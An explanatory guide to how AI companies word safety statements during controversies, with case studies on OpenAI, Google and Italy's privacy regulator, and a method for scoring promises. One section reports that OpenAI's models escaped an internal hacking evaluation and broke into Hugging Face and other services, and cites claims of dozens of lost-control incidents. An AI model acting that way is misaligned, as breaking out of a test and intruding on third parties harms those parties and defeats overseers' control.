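# How to read AI companies' safety statements made during public controversies

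## What are these statements, and what pressures shape them?

A safety statement is anything a company publishes, or tells the press, about the safety of its AI. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, published one titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. During an internal test of hacking skill, its models had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "confesses" in the post. But Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the post was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

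Both readings are defensible. OpenAI plainly admitted that its models had done it, but it put the admission under a headline about a partnership and ended with a compliment from Hugging Face's chief executive. Knowing who writes such statements and who will read them helps explain this mixture.

### The kinds of statement and their readers

| Kind | Usual author | Chief readers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's post on social media | The executive, often with the press office | The public, staff, investors |
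| Spokesperson's reply | The press office | Reporters, and readers of that day's story |
| Company blog post | Communications staff, engineers and lawyers together | Users, customers, the press, regulators |
| Post-mortem: an account of what went wrong, why, and what the company will change | Engineers and safety researchers | Outside researchers, regulators, rival companies |
| System card: a report of a model's safety tests, published with the model (Google says "model card") | The teams that tested the model | Researchers, business customers, regulators |
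| Safety framework: a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a limit | Safety and policy staff, with senior approval | Regulators, investors, staff, rival companies |

The byline seldom tells a reader much. The 21 July post, for example, is credited only to "OpenAI". In a handbook for companies in a crisis, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb recommends a drafting team from senior management, the general counsel's office, compliance, marketing, public relations and investor relations, so that somebody has each audience in mind. The resulting text is likely to be one that all of them can accept. An executive's post sounds more personal and is easier to quote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models," and the news story *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*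 (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the line the next day.

Companies write system cards and safety frameworks before a controversy, which is why critics cite them afterwards. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve that had done so. These documents can carry legal weight. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating a new California law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

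The audiences want different things. Users need to know whether they are in danger and what to do about it. Rivals want technical detail. Three days after OpenAI's post, Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more of it. Employees tend to come last. In *Crisis Management and Communications*, the communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs cites a survey of Danish organisations in which 67% had an explicit policy for talking to outsiders in a crisis, but only 31% had one for their own staff. He also cites Italian research which found that employees most wanted to hear how the company was correcting the problem, and that managers generally failed to tell them.

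Regulators can demand answers that the public never sees. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but disclosed 27 of them publicly. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if it is right, someone who read every public statement would still have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

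### Why lawyers limit what a company admits

A lawyer reviewing a draft statement has to consider how an opponent could use it in court. American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement offered as proof. But under *Rule 801. Exclusions from Hearsay*, part of the federal rules of evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it, and neither is a statement by the party's employee on a matter within the scope of the job. Cayce Myers, a legal scholar writing for the Institute for Public Relations, explains that press releases, social media posts and remarks to reporters can therefore all be admitted as evidence of fault, even if the speaker never testifies.

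Apologies get limited legal protection. In research from 2015, Myers counted 27 states and the District of Columbia with "I'm sorry" laws, which keep certain expressions of regret out of a trial. About half of these jurisdictions still allow an admission of fault in the apology to be used as evidence. The words also have to address victims and their families, and federal courts have no such exemption. A company can therefore say "we are sorry this happened" fairly safely in some places, but saying "we are sorry we did this" is risky in most. A commentary in JD Supra's *Corporate Apologies* blames what it calls the non-apology "apology" on fear for legal defences and insurance cover.

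Avoiding admissions of fault may not help a company. Myers points to litigation studies in which organisations that admitted wrongdoing faced fewer lawsuits afterwards, and adds that a statement is only evidence, which a jury may ignore. Still, a public confession makes a case harder to argue, so most lawyers would rather their clients didn't make one. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the absence of an admission about whether the company was at fault.

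The Hugging Face affair illustrates the risk. OpenAI had explained that it ran its test without "production classifiers", the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. Two weeks later, fifteen state attorneys general quoted that phrase to Altman in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), along with a commentator's paraphrase, "no guardrails". They asked OpenAI to stop this kind of testing, which they defined using words from OpenAI's own post. They also told the company to preserve all materials relating to its public statements about the break-in, presumably including drafts.

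Promises carry their own legal risk. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that when California sued in November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of its unfair competition law. A lawyer who knows about this case will prefer "we are working to improve" to "we will finish by March".

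### Why the first statement comes before the facts

Public relations advice creates the opposite pressure. Coombs tells companies to respond within the first hour. A crisis creates what practitioners call an information vacuum, and if the company does not fill it, somebody else will, perhaps an opponent and perhaps with errors. He concedes that an early response may contain little that is new, but its purpose is to establish the company as a source and present its side of the story. To save time, he recommends that companies prepare template statements with blanks for the details and have the legal department approve them before any crisis occurs. Some of the stock phrasing in AI companies' safety statements may well come from such templates.

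Companies also have an incentive to disclose bad news first. Researchers call this "stealing thunder", a phrase borrowed from trial lawyers, who raise the weakness in their own case before the other side can. Coombs's *State of Crisis Communication* reviews experiments in which the same crisis did less damage to a company's reputation when the company itself broke the news. In one study he discusses elsewhere, the choice of response made no further difference once the company had disclosed first. OpenAI did this only partly. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI then named itself.

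A company that responds quickly gives up some accuracy. OpenAI called its findings "preliminary", and a week later it added that the models had also got into accounts on four other services. A company in this position does not yet know what went wrong, but it can promise to find out, so early statements contain many promises to investigate and report. Long before today's AI companies did this, Coombs warned in the Institute for Public Relations' original *Crisis Management and Communications* that managers often promise more information during a crisis and will lose the public's trust if they do not deliver it.

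### Coombs's theory: deny, diminish, rebuild

Coombs is best known for situational crisis communication theory, an attempt to work out which response suits which crisis. He starts from attribution theory in psychology. When something sudden and bad happens, people look for a cause, and they blame either the circumstances or the organisation. If they blame the organisation, they get angry, think worse of it, buy less from it and complain about it to others. Coombs's central claim is that the more the public blames the organisation, the more it should do for the victims and the less it should defend itself.

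The main responses fall into three groups. Suppose a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The company's replies below are invented.

- **Deny.** The company says that there is no crisis or that it had no part in one, or it turns on somebody else. "That screenshot is a forgery, and our chatbot never wrote it."
- **Diminish.** The company accepts a connection but plays down its control over the event, or the harm. "A rare glitch produced the reply, and very few people saw it."
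- **Rebuild.** The company takes responsibility and apologises, pays compensation, or both. "We released this feature too early, we are sorry, and we will pay the user's medical bills."

Coombs adds two supplements that can go with any of these, reminding people of past good works and praising those who helped. Real statements combine these approaches freely. In an email that Boone quotes, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the California lawsuit by suggesting that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge common to every major AI lab, which looks like an attempt to diminish. He then listed the reports and safeguards the company had produced since July, which looks like a reminder.

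Coombs sorts crises by type to predict how much people will blame the company. They hardly blame it for a natural disaster or for tampering by an outsider, blame it a little for an accident with a technical cause, and blame it a great deal for human error or deliberate misconduct. A history of similar crises or an existing bad reputation increases the blame. Coombs turns this into rules in the Institute for Public Relations guide. Every victim should get safety instructions, sympathy and news of any corrective action. If a company with a clean record has a technical accident, it is enough to add an excuse or a justification. The same accident at a company with a bad record calls for compensation or an apology, as does any crisis the public thinks the company could have prevented.

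AI is hard to place in this scheme because people disagree about where technical failure ends and human error begins. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, complained to Straight Arrow that the Hugging Face story had become one about a model that "went rogue", when it could have been one about a badly run experiment. OpenAI's post does not use the word "rogue", though OpenAI did describe its models as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths". The two explanations are far apart on Coombs's scale, because the public sees an accident if the model is to blame, but something preventable if the people who built the test environment are. Public perception drives the theory, as the crisis researcher Claeys says in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Communicating Clearly*: "It’s not as much about how accountable you are".

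Researchers have changed their advice on denial more sharply than on any other response. Denial works well in simple experiments, since a company with no part in a crisis has nothing to answer for. But Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial’s effectiveness in crisis communication*, object that such experiments leave out what happens when the company is later found responsible. Coombs advises companies to use denial only against false rumours, and to avoid it even when responsibility is unclear, because a denial that is later proved false does more damage than the original crisis would have done.

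All of this concerns reputation. Researchers typically give people an account of a crisis and a company's response, then ask what they think of the company and whether they would still buy from it. They do not check whether anyone fixed the fault. Coombs does put public safety ahead of reputation, and he wants companies to report corrective action, but in the experiments that action appears only as a sentence in the company's message. An apology could therefore get the same score whether or not the company meant it. The gap between protecting reputation and fixing the fault is widest for denial, which "protects reputation but does not address the hazard" (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*).

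### What a company can actually change

Whether a company has fixed a fault depends on where the fault was, and a few technical terms cover most of the possibilities. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers, using huge amounts of text and graded attempts at tasks. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, before or after release. Deployment means putting a model to use, either by the public or inside the company. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company gives a chatbot before the user types anything. A rollback replaces a new version of a model or product with the earlier one.

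These repairs differ in how long they take and how reliably they work. An engineer can rewrite a system prompt, or change it back, in minutes. A rollback is also quick, but it only works if the old version still exists and did not have the same fault. Retraining takes longer, and nobody can be sure beforehand that it will remove the behaviour without disturbing something else. Companies therefore tend to use several protections at once. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that one failure does less harm.

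A safeguard used at one stage may do nothing at another. OpenAI wrote in July that it had left its deployment safeguards off during the test to measure what the models could do without them. In its technical report the following month, OpenAI argued that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the break-in as unsafe. Both statements can be true, but safeguards that were off during the test did not protect Hugging Face.

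## How do you tell a promise from the sentences around it?

Most sentences in a safety statement describe the product, report past work or express concern without making a promise, but a hurried reader can mistake them for commitments. Real promises are also easy to miss, because companies often put them in the second half of a sentence about something else. Readers can avoid both mistakes by checking, sentence by sentence, what the company has committed to do.

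### Sorting the sentences

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use some sentences to act rather than to describe. Someone who says "I bet you ten pounds" has made a bet, and someone who says "I promise to pay" has made a promise. On Austin's account an insincere promise is still a promise, so an outsider can tell a company's promises from its other sentences without knowing what anyone at the company privately intended.

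In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle listed the conditions a promise has to meet. The speaker must be talking about their own future act. The listener must want it done, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would have done it anyway. The speaker must also take on an obligation to do it.

Much company prose fails these conditions. "We hope to" and "we are exploring" create no obligation. "Governments will need to act" is about what others should do. "We will continue to invest in safety" is a borderline case, since a company can keep that promise by carrying on as before. So the word "will" doesn't reliably mark a promise, and a company can promise without it, as in "the fix arrives on Friday".

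Suppose again that a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The company might publish five kinds of sentences. These examples are invented.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed action: a change that the company says it has already made | "On Tuesday we switched off answers about doses." | Ask the chatbot about a dose |
| Dated promise: a named act by a named date or within a named period | "We will publish our test results by 30 June." | Look for the results on 1 July |
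| Undated promise: an act with no date, or with a phrase such as "soon" | "We will soon improve our medical safeguards." | Very little, since the company can never be late |
| Conditional promise: an act that the company owes only if something happens | "If more than one test answer in 1,000 is dangerous, we will withdraw the feature." | Whether the condition came about, provided the company publishes its tests |
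| Statement of values: what the company cares about | "Nothing matters more to us than our users' safety." | Nothing |

Descriptions of current practice, such as "we test every model", are best grouped with completed actions, because an outsider can try to check them today. They do not oblige the company to continue the practice. Readers can set aside background facts and opinions about public policy. If a sentence contains two kinds of statement, readers can split it and sort each part separately.

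Conditional promises need the most careful reading. Safety frameworks consist largely of them, and the company usually runs the test for whether the condition has been met. If it keeps the results private, outsiders can't tell whether the promise never took effect or the company broke it.

### Six questions and a score

Once you have found a promise, you can ask who will act, what they will do, to which products, by when, how anyone will measure the result, and who will check it. Some answers only look adequate. If "the industry" is to act, for instance, no particular company can break the promise.

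A simple score for a statement's precision is the share of its promises that name both an act and a date or measure. In the painkiller example, three of the five sentences are promises. The dated one names an act and a date, and the conditional one names an act and a measure, but the undated one has neither, so the score is two out of three, or 67%. An event that outsiders can see happen, such as a product launch, can stand in for a date.

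The score measures only wording. A company could score 100% if its only promise were to publish a blog post next Tuesday. A statement without promises has no score, rather than a score of zero.

### How climate researchers measure cheap talk

Finance researchers have tried something similar on a far larger scale. *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) presents an index of "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker, based on what companies write about climate in their annual reports. According to the researchers' summary for PRI, a network of investors, a language model called ClimateBERT identifies climate commitments and actions and classes them as specific if they include numbers that somebody could check. The index is the number of non-specific commitments divided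 by the total number of commitments. A company with 20 commitments, 15 of them without figures, would get 75%.

In the working-paper version, Leippold, Bingler and colleagues (2022) applied this to 14,584 annual reports published from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World share index. Among climate initiatives, only those in which investors press particular companies directly were associated with less cheap talk. Voluntary disclosure schemes did not help, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes voluntary pledges will make AI companies more precise, though climate reporting may be a poor guide to AI. They also found that companies with more cheap talk tended to have faster growth in emissions and more bad press. Across thousands of reports, then, vague wording does seem to be some evidence about conduct, but that doesn't mean it is strong evidence in the case of a single statement.

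A company that does well has a low index and a high promise score. The index counts actions as well as commitments, so a company can lower its index by describing past achievements with numbers. The promise score leaves out completed actions because it is meant to measure what the company owes from now on.

Automatic sorting can mistake a statement of what needs to be done for a promise to do it. *ESGPT* (2026), a paper on language models for corporate reporting, gives an example in which a company's report quotes the United Nations Environment Programme on what limiting warming to 1.5°C will involve, such as phasing out coal. The researchers asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whether the passage was about climate commitments and actions. All five answered yes, which was wrong because the company had not undertaken anything. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a difficulty,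 so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake, and newer models may do better. A person reading a two-page statement can avoid the mistake by applying Searle's second condition.

Small numbers are a bigger problem for AI companies' statements than for annual reports. An annual report may contain dozens of commitments, but a blog post may contain only five, so a judgement about one sentence can move the score by 20 percentage points. Anyone who publishes such a score should also publish the sorted sentences.

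### OpenAI's post of 5 April 2023

OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) during a bad week for the company. The news article *Amidst controversies, OpenAI insists safety is mission critical* (2023) recounts that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models like GPT-4, OpenAI's newest. Someone had also filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Federal Trade Commission, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, which took ChatGPT offline there. The article called the post a "rebuttal-apology hybrid". SiliconANGLE's *Amid ‘hallucinations,’ OpenAI details how it’s striving to improve the accuracy* (2023) reports that the post came hours after President Biden had called on AI developers to take responsibility for the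 safety of their products.

OpenAI mentioned none of this in the post. But three of its headings, on children, privacy and factual accuracy, match the Garante's complaints, and it pointed out twice that it had waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4, which looks like an answer to the letter.

Four of the post's 48 sentences contain something that could pass for a promise. One of the four contains two, so there are five in total. The table shows all five, with a few other sentences for comparison.

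| Words from the post | Kind | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| "we spent more than 6 months working across the organization" | Completed action | Only OpenAI's records could confirm it |
| "we use Thorn’s Safer to detect, review and report it" | Current practice | Precise: names the tool used against child abuse images |
| "are looking into verification options" | Undated promise, at most | About checking users' ages |
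| "working on features that will allow developers to set stricter standards" | Undated promise | Names a product feature, but no date |
| "We will be increasingly cautious" | Undated promise | Names no act |
| "will continue to enhance safety precautions" | Undated promise | Names no particular precaution |
| "will continue to foster collaboration and open dialogue" | Undated promise | OpenAI could keep it by holding meetings |
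| "OpenAI is committed to keeping powerful AI safe and broadly beneficial" | Statement of values | Sounds like a promise, but names no act |

None of the five promises has a date or a measure, so the score is zero out of five. A strict reader would drop "looking into" and "working on", which describe what OpenAI was already doing, and get zero out of three. A generous reader might count "Prior to releasing any new system we conduct rigorous testing" as a standing promise. It names an act, and outsiders can see when a release happens, so the score would rise to one out of six. That one would be questionable, though, because OpenAI did not say what makes testing rigorous.

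In five more sentences, OpenAI states its beliefs, for example that society needs time to adjust to AI. In one of them, OpenAI says it "may sometimes be necessary" to take longer than six months over safety. This sounds like a conditional promise, but OpenAI names no condition and does not say that it will wait.

The post's precise sentences are nearly all about the past. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40% more likely to produce factual content. Figures like these would earn the company credit on the climate researchers' index, and the post does describe real work, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about what OpenAI would do next.

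### What became of the age checks

The half-sentence about age verification would probably have been forgotten if a regulator had not taken up the same subject. On 11 April, six days after the post, the Garante offered to lift its order if OpenAI met nine demands. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the regulator's later decision against the company, lists them again. The eighth demand concerned age verification, and applying the six questions shows how far it differed from OpenAI's wording.

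| Question | OpenAI's post, 5 April | The Garante's demand, 11 April |
|---|---|---|
| Who will act? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What will they do? | Look into options | Submit a plan, then introduce age verification |
| To which products? | "our AI tools" | ChatGPT in Italy |
| By when? | No date | Plan by 31 May 2023, checks by 30 September 2023 |
| Measured how? | No measure | Must exclude children under 13, and older minors without a parent's permission |
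| Checked by whom? | Nobody named | The Garante |

A separate demand, due by the end of April, was for a simpler age gate. New users had to enter a date of birth, and existing users had to declare that they were over 13. Those under 18 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. A child could get past this by lying. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven demands, and ChatGPT became available again in Italy. Fortune (2023) overstated the age gate by describing it as a tool to "verify" ages. It also quoted OpenAI as saying that it had "addressed or clarified the issues", but a company can clarify an issue without changing anything.

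OpenAI sent its plan for proper age verification on 31 May, the day it was due. The plan listed possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, credit cards and an outside firm, and OpenAI pointed out that Europe had no common standard. The Garante replied that the company had to choose for itself by September. On 29 September, a day before the deadline, OpenAI announced it had chosen Yoti, a firm that estimates a person's age from a selfie or reads it from an identity document.

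It is unclear whether the checks were running by the deadline. On 20 November, OpenAI told the Garante that it had changed some of the methods after a short trial, and its paperwork covered only users in Italy. So OpenAI chose a supplier on time and, within about seven weeks of the deadline, had tried some form of verification in one country.

OpenAI later argued that neither Italian nor European law required such checks and that it had gone along voluntarily. The regulator, Garante Privacy, seems to have given the April post no weight. In its view, OpenAI showed a commitment to consider age checks only after the demand of 11 April, but the post came before that demand. Either the post was not in the file, or the Garante did not think that "looking into" amounted to a commitment.

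ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI on 20 December 2024. Of that, €9 million was for three linked failings before 30 March 2023: OpenAI had not established a legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it, and had no age checks. This part of the fine therefore penalised OpenAI for lacking age checks before it had said anything about them, and the age gate it added later counted in its favour. Another €320,000 was for not notifying the Garante of a data leak.

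The remaining €5.68 million was for breaking one of the nine demands, and it shows why the last two of the six questions matter. The Garante had told OpenAI to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May 2023, and to agree its contents with the Garante in advance. On 15 May OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers, one of which also ran an interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati. OpenAI had acted by the deadline, but it had agreed nothing with the Garante beforehand, and the Garante decided that the campaign was too short and too narrow to reach the public. OpenAI replied that it had had little time and had perhaps misread the demand. Because the demand specified the media and required prior agreement, the two sides could argue over definite terms.

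A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 18 March 2026, the court heard OpenAI's challenge and annulled the whole decision on a point of jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). European privacy law puts one national regulator in charge of a company that operates across borders, and Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024. The Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's regulator then, nine months before it decided on the fine.

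The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, including those about age checks (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt this in *Establish, Then Escape?*. According to PPC Land, they wrote on the European Law Blog that it is far from clear that Ireland can rule on what OpenAI did before it had a European base, which may mean that no regulator can. The Garante could still take the case to Italy's supreme court, but as of 21 November 2026, Digital Policy Alert's database of regulation listed no further step in its entry *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

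The age checks have lasted longer than the fine. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, a separate company, Persona, was verifying the ages of users in Italy by selfie, identity document or both. OpenAI deactivates the accounts of people in Italy who miss the verification deadline. More widely, OpenAI now also estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, a system it introduced after later controversies. An outsider could reasonably say that OpenAI eventually kept its April 2023 promise, though it had promised so little that almost any outcome would have fitted.

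### Six ways to stay vague

A missing date is the simplest kind of vagueness. A company that promises to act "over time", "soon" or "in the coming weeks" can keep postponing without missing a deadline. After enough months, a reader can reasonably say the company has dropped the promise, but the reader has to decide how many months are enough, and the company can always disagree.

Undefined quantities are harder to spot. "Increasingly cautious" obviously has no unit, but a percentage can be nearly as uninformative. OpenAI gave no starting point for its 82% reduction, which could mean a fall from 50% of requests to 9% or from 1% to 0.18%. A few months later, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. Even with that figure, people disagreed about whether the company had honoured the pledge.

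A promise's scope is often unclear because the company writes "our products" or "our users" before it has decided which ones it means. In April 2023, OpenAI mentioned age verification in a sentence about its AI tools in general, but the checks it introduced that autumn were for Italy. Readers elsewhere could easily have thought the company was about to verify their children's ages too.

A company may also leave out the cause of a fault, so readers can't judge whether the promised repair addresses it. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some paying customers' names, email addresses and partial card details. OpenAI did not mention this in the privacy section of its April post. It had already published a separate account of the leak, and it told the Garante that it had traced the bug to open-source software and fixed it the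 same day.

The statement also lacks an outside check. OpenAI wrote that it asks outside experts for feedback before a release, but it named no expert and did not say whether the experts could publish their findings or delay the release. Such feedback may well improve a product, but it gives the public no evidence unless someone outside the company is free to report it.

The last kind is a term that the company can define later, once it knows which definition suits it. This kind is the most useful to a company because it can remain even in a carefully written pledge. Google provides two examples.

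In July 2023 Google and other companies agreed at the White House to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing ones. The reports were to include safety evaluations, serious limitations and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave, but the pledge was much less specific about when they were due. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published them. It published a model card later that month, so "forthcoming" was true, but people had already been using the model for weeks, and a safety report is most useful to them before they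 start.

Google had made a similar pledge at the Seoul summit, but that one excused companies from being open about their safety evaluations where doing so would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The exception is sensible, since a company should not publish instructions for a weapon, but it lets the company judge what is disproportionate. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the spokesperson's statement did not address the question.

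The second example comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

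The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that further safety tests had shown the model was fit for release. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would make the first reply wrong. The inference is reasonable, though Gallagher is a critic of the company.

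Even if the first reply was accurate, it did not settle the matter. The framework refers to an increase in performance, and it is hard to see how a score that more than doubles would not be "material". Google could still argue that a higher score on reasoning puzzles creates no new danger if the model simply had more time to think. The second reply may mean that Google did exactly what its framework requires, since the quoted commitment is to evaluate and does not mention publishing, but outsiders cannot tell without the results.

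### When vagueness is reasonable

Some vagueness is honest. In April 2023 OpenAI did not know which method of age verification would work. If it had promised the methods it favoured that September, it would have had to retract part of that promise by November, after the trial. A company in the first days of a crisis knows even less, and a precise promise based on a wrong diagnosis can commit engineers to fixing the wrong thing. Naming a date also carries legal risk.

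Precise promises can also distort the tests they depend on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, has defended its decision to abandon its binding commitments. The old rules would have forced a slowdown if a model crossed certain thresholds, and Gallagher quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to the pressure. His objection is still serious, because a looser rule applied honestly may be safer than a strict one that gives people a reason to misread their results. It is also convenient for a company that wants to release its next model. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher also cites, similarly argues that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards in advance.

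Some companies choose to be precise anyway. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study of corporate climate reporting, refers to signalling theory, the idea that firms make commitments others can verify in order to stand out from vaguer competitors. Such a commitment is believable partly because the firm risks failing in public.

Not being sure how to fix a problem is a weak excuse for giving no dates at all. The Garante gave OpenAI one deadline for a plan and a later one for the checks themselves, and let it choose the method. Even without a regulator, a company that does not yet know what went wrong can promise to publish its findings by a certain day, even if it can only report then that it needs more time.

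## How can an outsider find out whether a promise was kept?

Follow-through, meaning what a company did about a promise, gets one of six fixed grades. Fixed grades make it harder for one person to call a late, half-finished measure a success while another calls it a betrayal.

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Kept on time | The company did everything it named by the due date |
| Kept late | It did everything it named, but after the due date |
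| Partly kept | It did some of what it named, or covered only some of the products or people it named |
| Replaced | It did something else about the same danger |
| Dropped | It withdrew the promise, or a year has passed since the due date without an act that outsiders would have noticed |
| Unknown | Outsiders cannot tell, or it is too early to say |

If a promise has no due date, the reader has to set one. A workable scale is one month for "in the coming days", three months for "in the coming weeks", six months for "soon" and a year if the company gives no hint at all. These periods are arbitrary, but it is important to choose them before finding out what the company did, because it is easy to give more time to a company you like. An overdue promise stays marked "unknown", with a note that it is late, until the company acts or a further year passes.

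On this scale, Google kept its promise of a "forthcoming" model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on time. People used the model for weeks without a card, but that counts against Google's earlier pledge at the White House, which needs a separate grade.

The White House pledges also show when a promise counts as partly kept. In 2023 companies promised to run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding faults in a company's systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models. The pledge covered those problems, so OpenAI only partly kept its promise. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, but their schemes technically complied because the pledge was so vague. A grader should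 follow the pledge's wording, rather than what they wish the company had promised, and record separately that the measure is weak.

When a company replaces what it promised with something else, the grade depends on whether the substitute addresses the same danger. If it doesn't, the company has dropped the promise. If it does, the grade is "replaced", with a note if the company didn't announce the change before anybody asked. "Replaced" is not always a criticism, because the substitute may be better than the original promise. Meta, for example, told Transformer that it did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, as the White House pledge required, but did test their ability to hack autonomously. The substitute is defensible, since a model that can't break into computers would struggle to copy itself onto one, but Meta gave this explanation in reply to a reporter.

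### Introduced, working, lasting

The grades mostly record whether a company introduced a measure, not whether it works or has lasted. OpenAI introduced its first age gate in Italy on time, for instance, but any child who lied could get past it. If the company behind the invented painkiller chatbot says it has switched off answers about doses, an outsider can check whether it has done anything by asking one question. To find out whether the block works, they have to rephrase the question, ask in other languages and pretend to be a nurse. They also have to repeat these tests in six months to see whether the block has lasted, since the company may have moved its users to a new model by then.

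Rare faults are especially hard to check from outside. If the chatbot still gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 replies, someone who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The company can search its own records of real conversations, so it may know whether the fault is fixed even when nobody else does.

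### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest evidence to find is what the company itself publishes. Release notes, which list the changes in each new version, are useful for dating changes. They are less useful for finding out whether a safeguard was removed, since a company has little reason to advertise that. Published system prompts and code show the exact wording of an instruction and sometimes every later edit, but they don't show whether the product is running that version or what the company changed in training.

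System cards contain test results, which are closer to evidence that a measure works, but they can give too little detail for an outsider to check. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it reported a score from an internal test of hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*).

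Archived web pages can show that a company changed a statement and roughly when, as they did for the same launch. OpenAI published its announcement on 3 September, withdrew it and then republished it with different figures. Forlini compared copies in the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. The first five copies, the last saved at 3:11 p.m., gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%. The sixth, saved at 5:20 p.m., gave it as 2%. OpenAI later restored the original figure. It said it had been correcting the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available models perform, and some of its edits raised the scores of its rival Anthropic. The archived copies can't show why OpenAI changed the figure.

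A company can also remove a promise from its website without abandoning it. In March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed some of its White House commitments from its website. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that this was not "a change in substance", that the company still followed the commitments and that it was working on a fix, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A deletion is a reason to ask the company about the promise, but outsiders should not call the promise "dropped" until the company answers or its conduct contradicts the promise.

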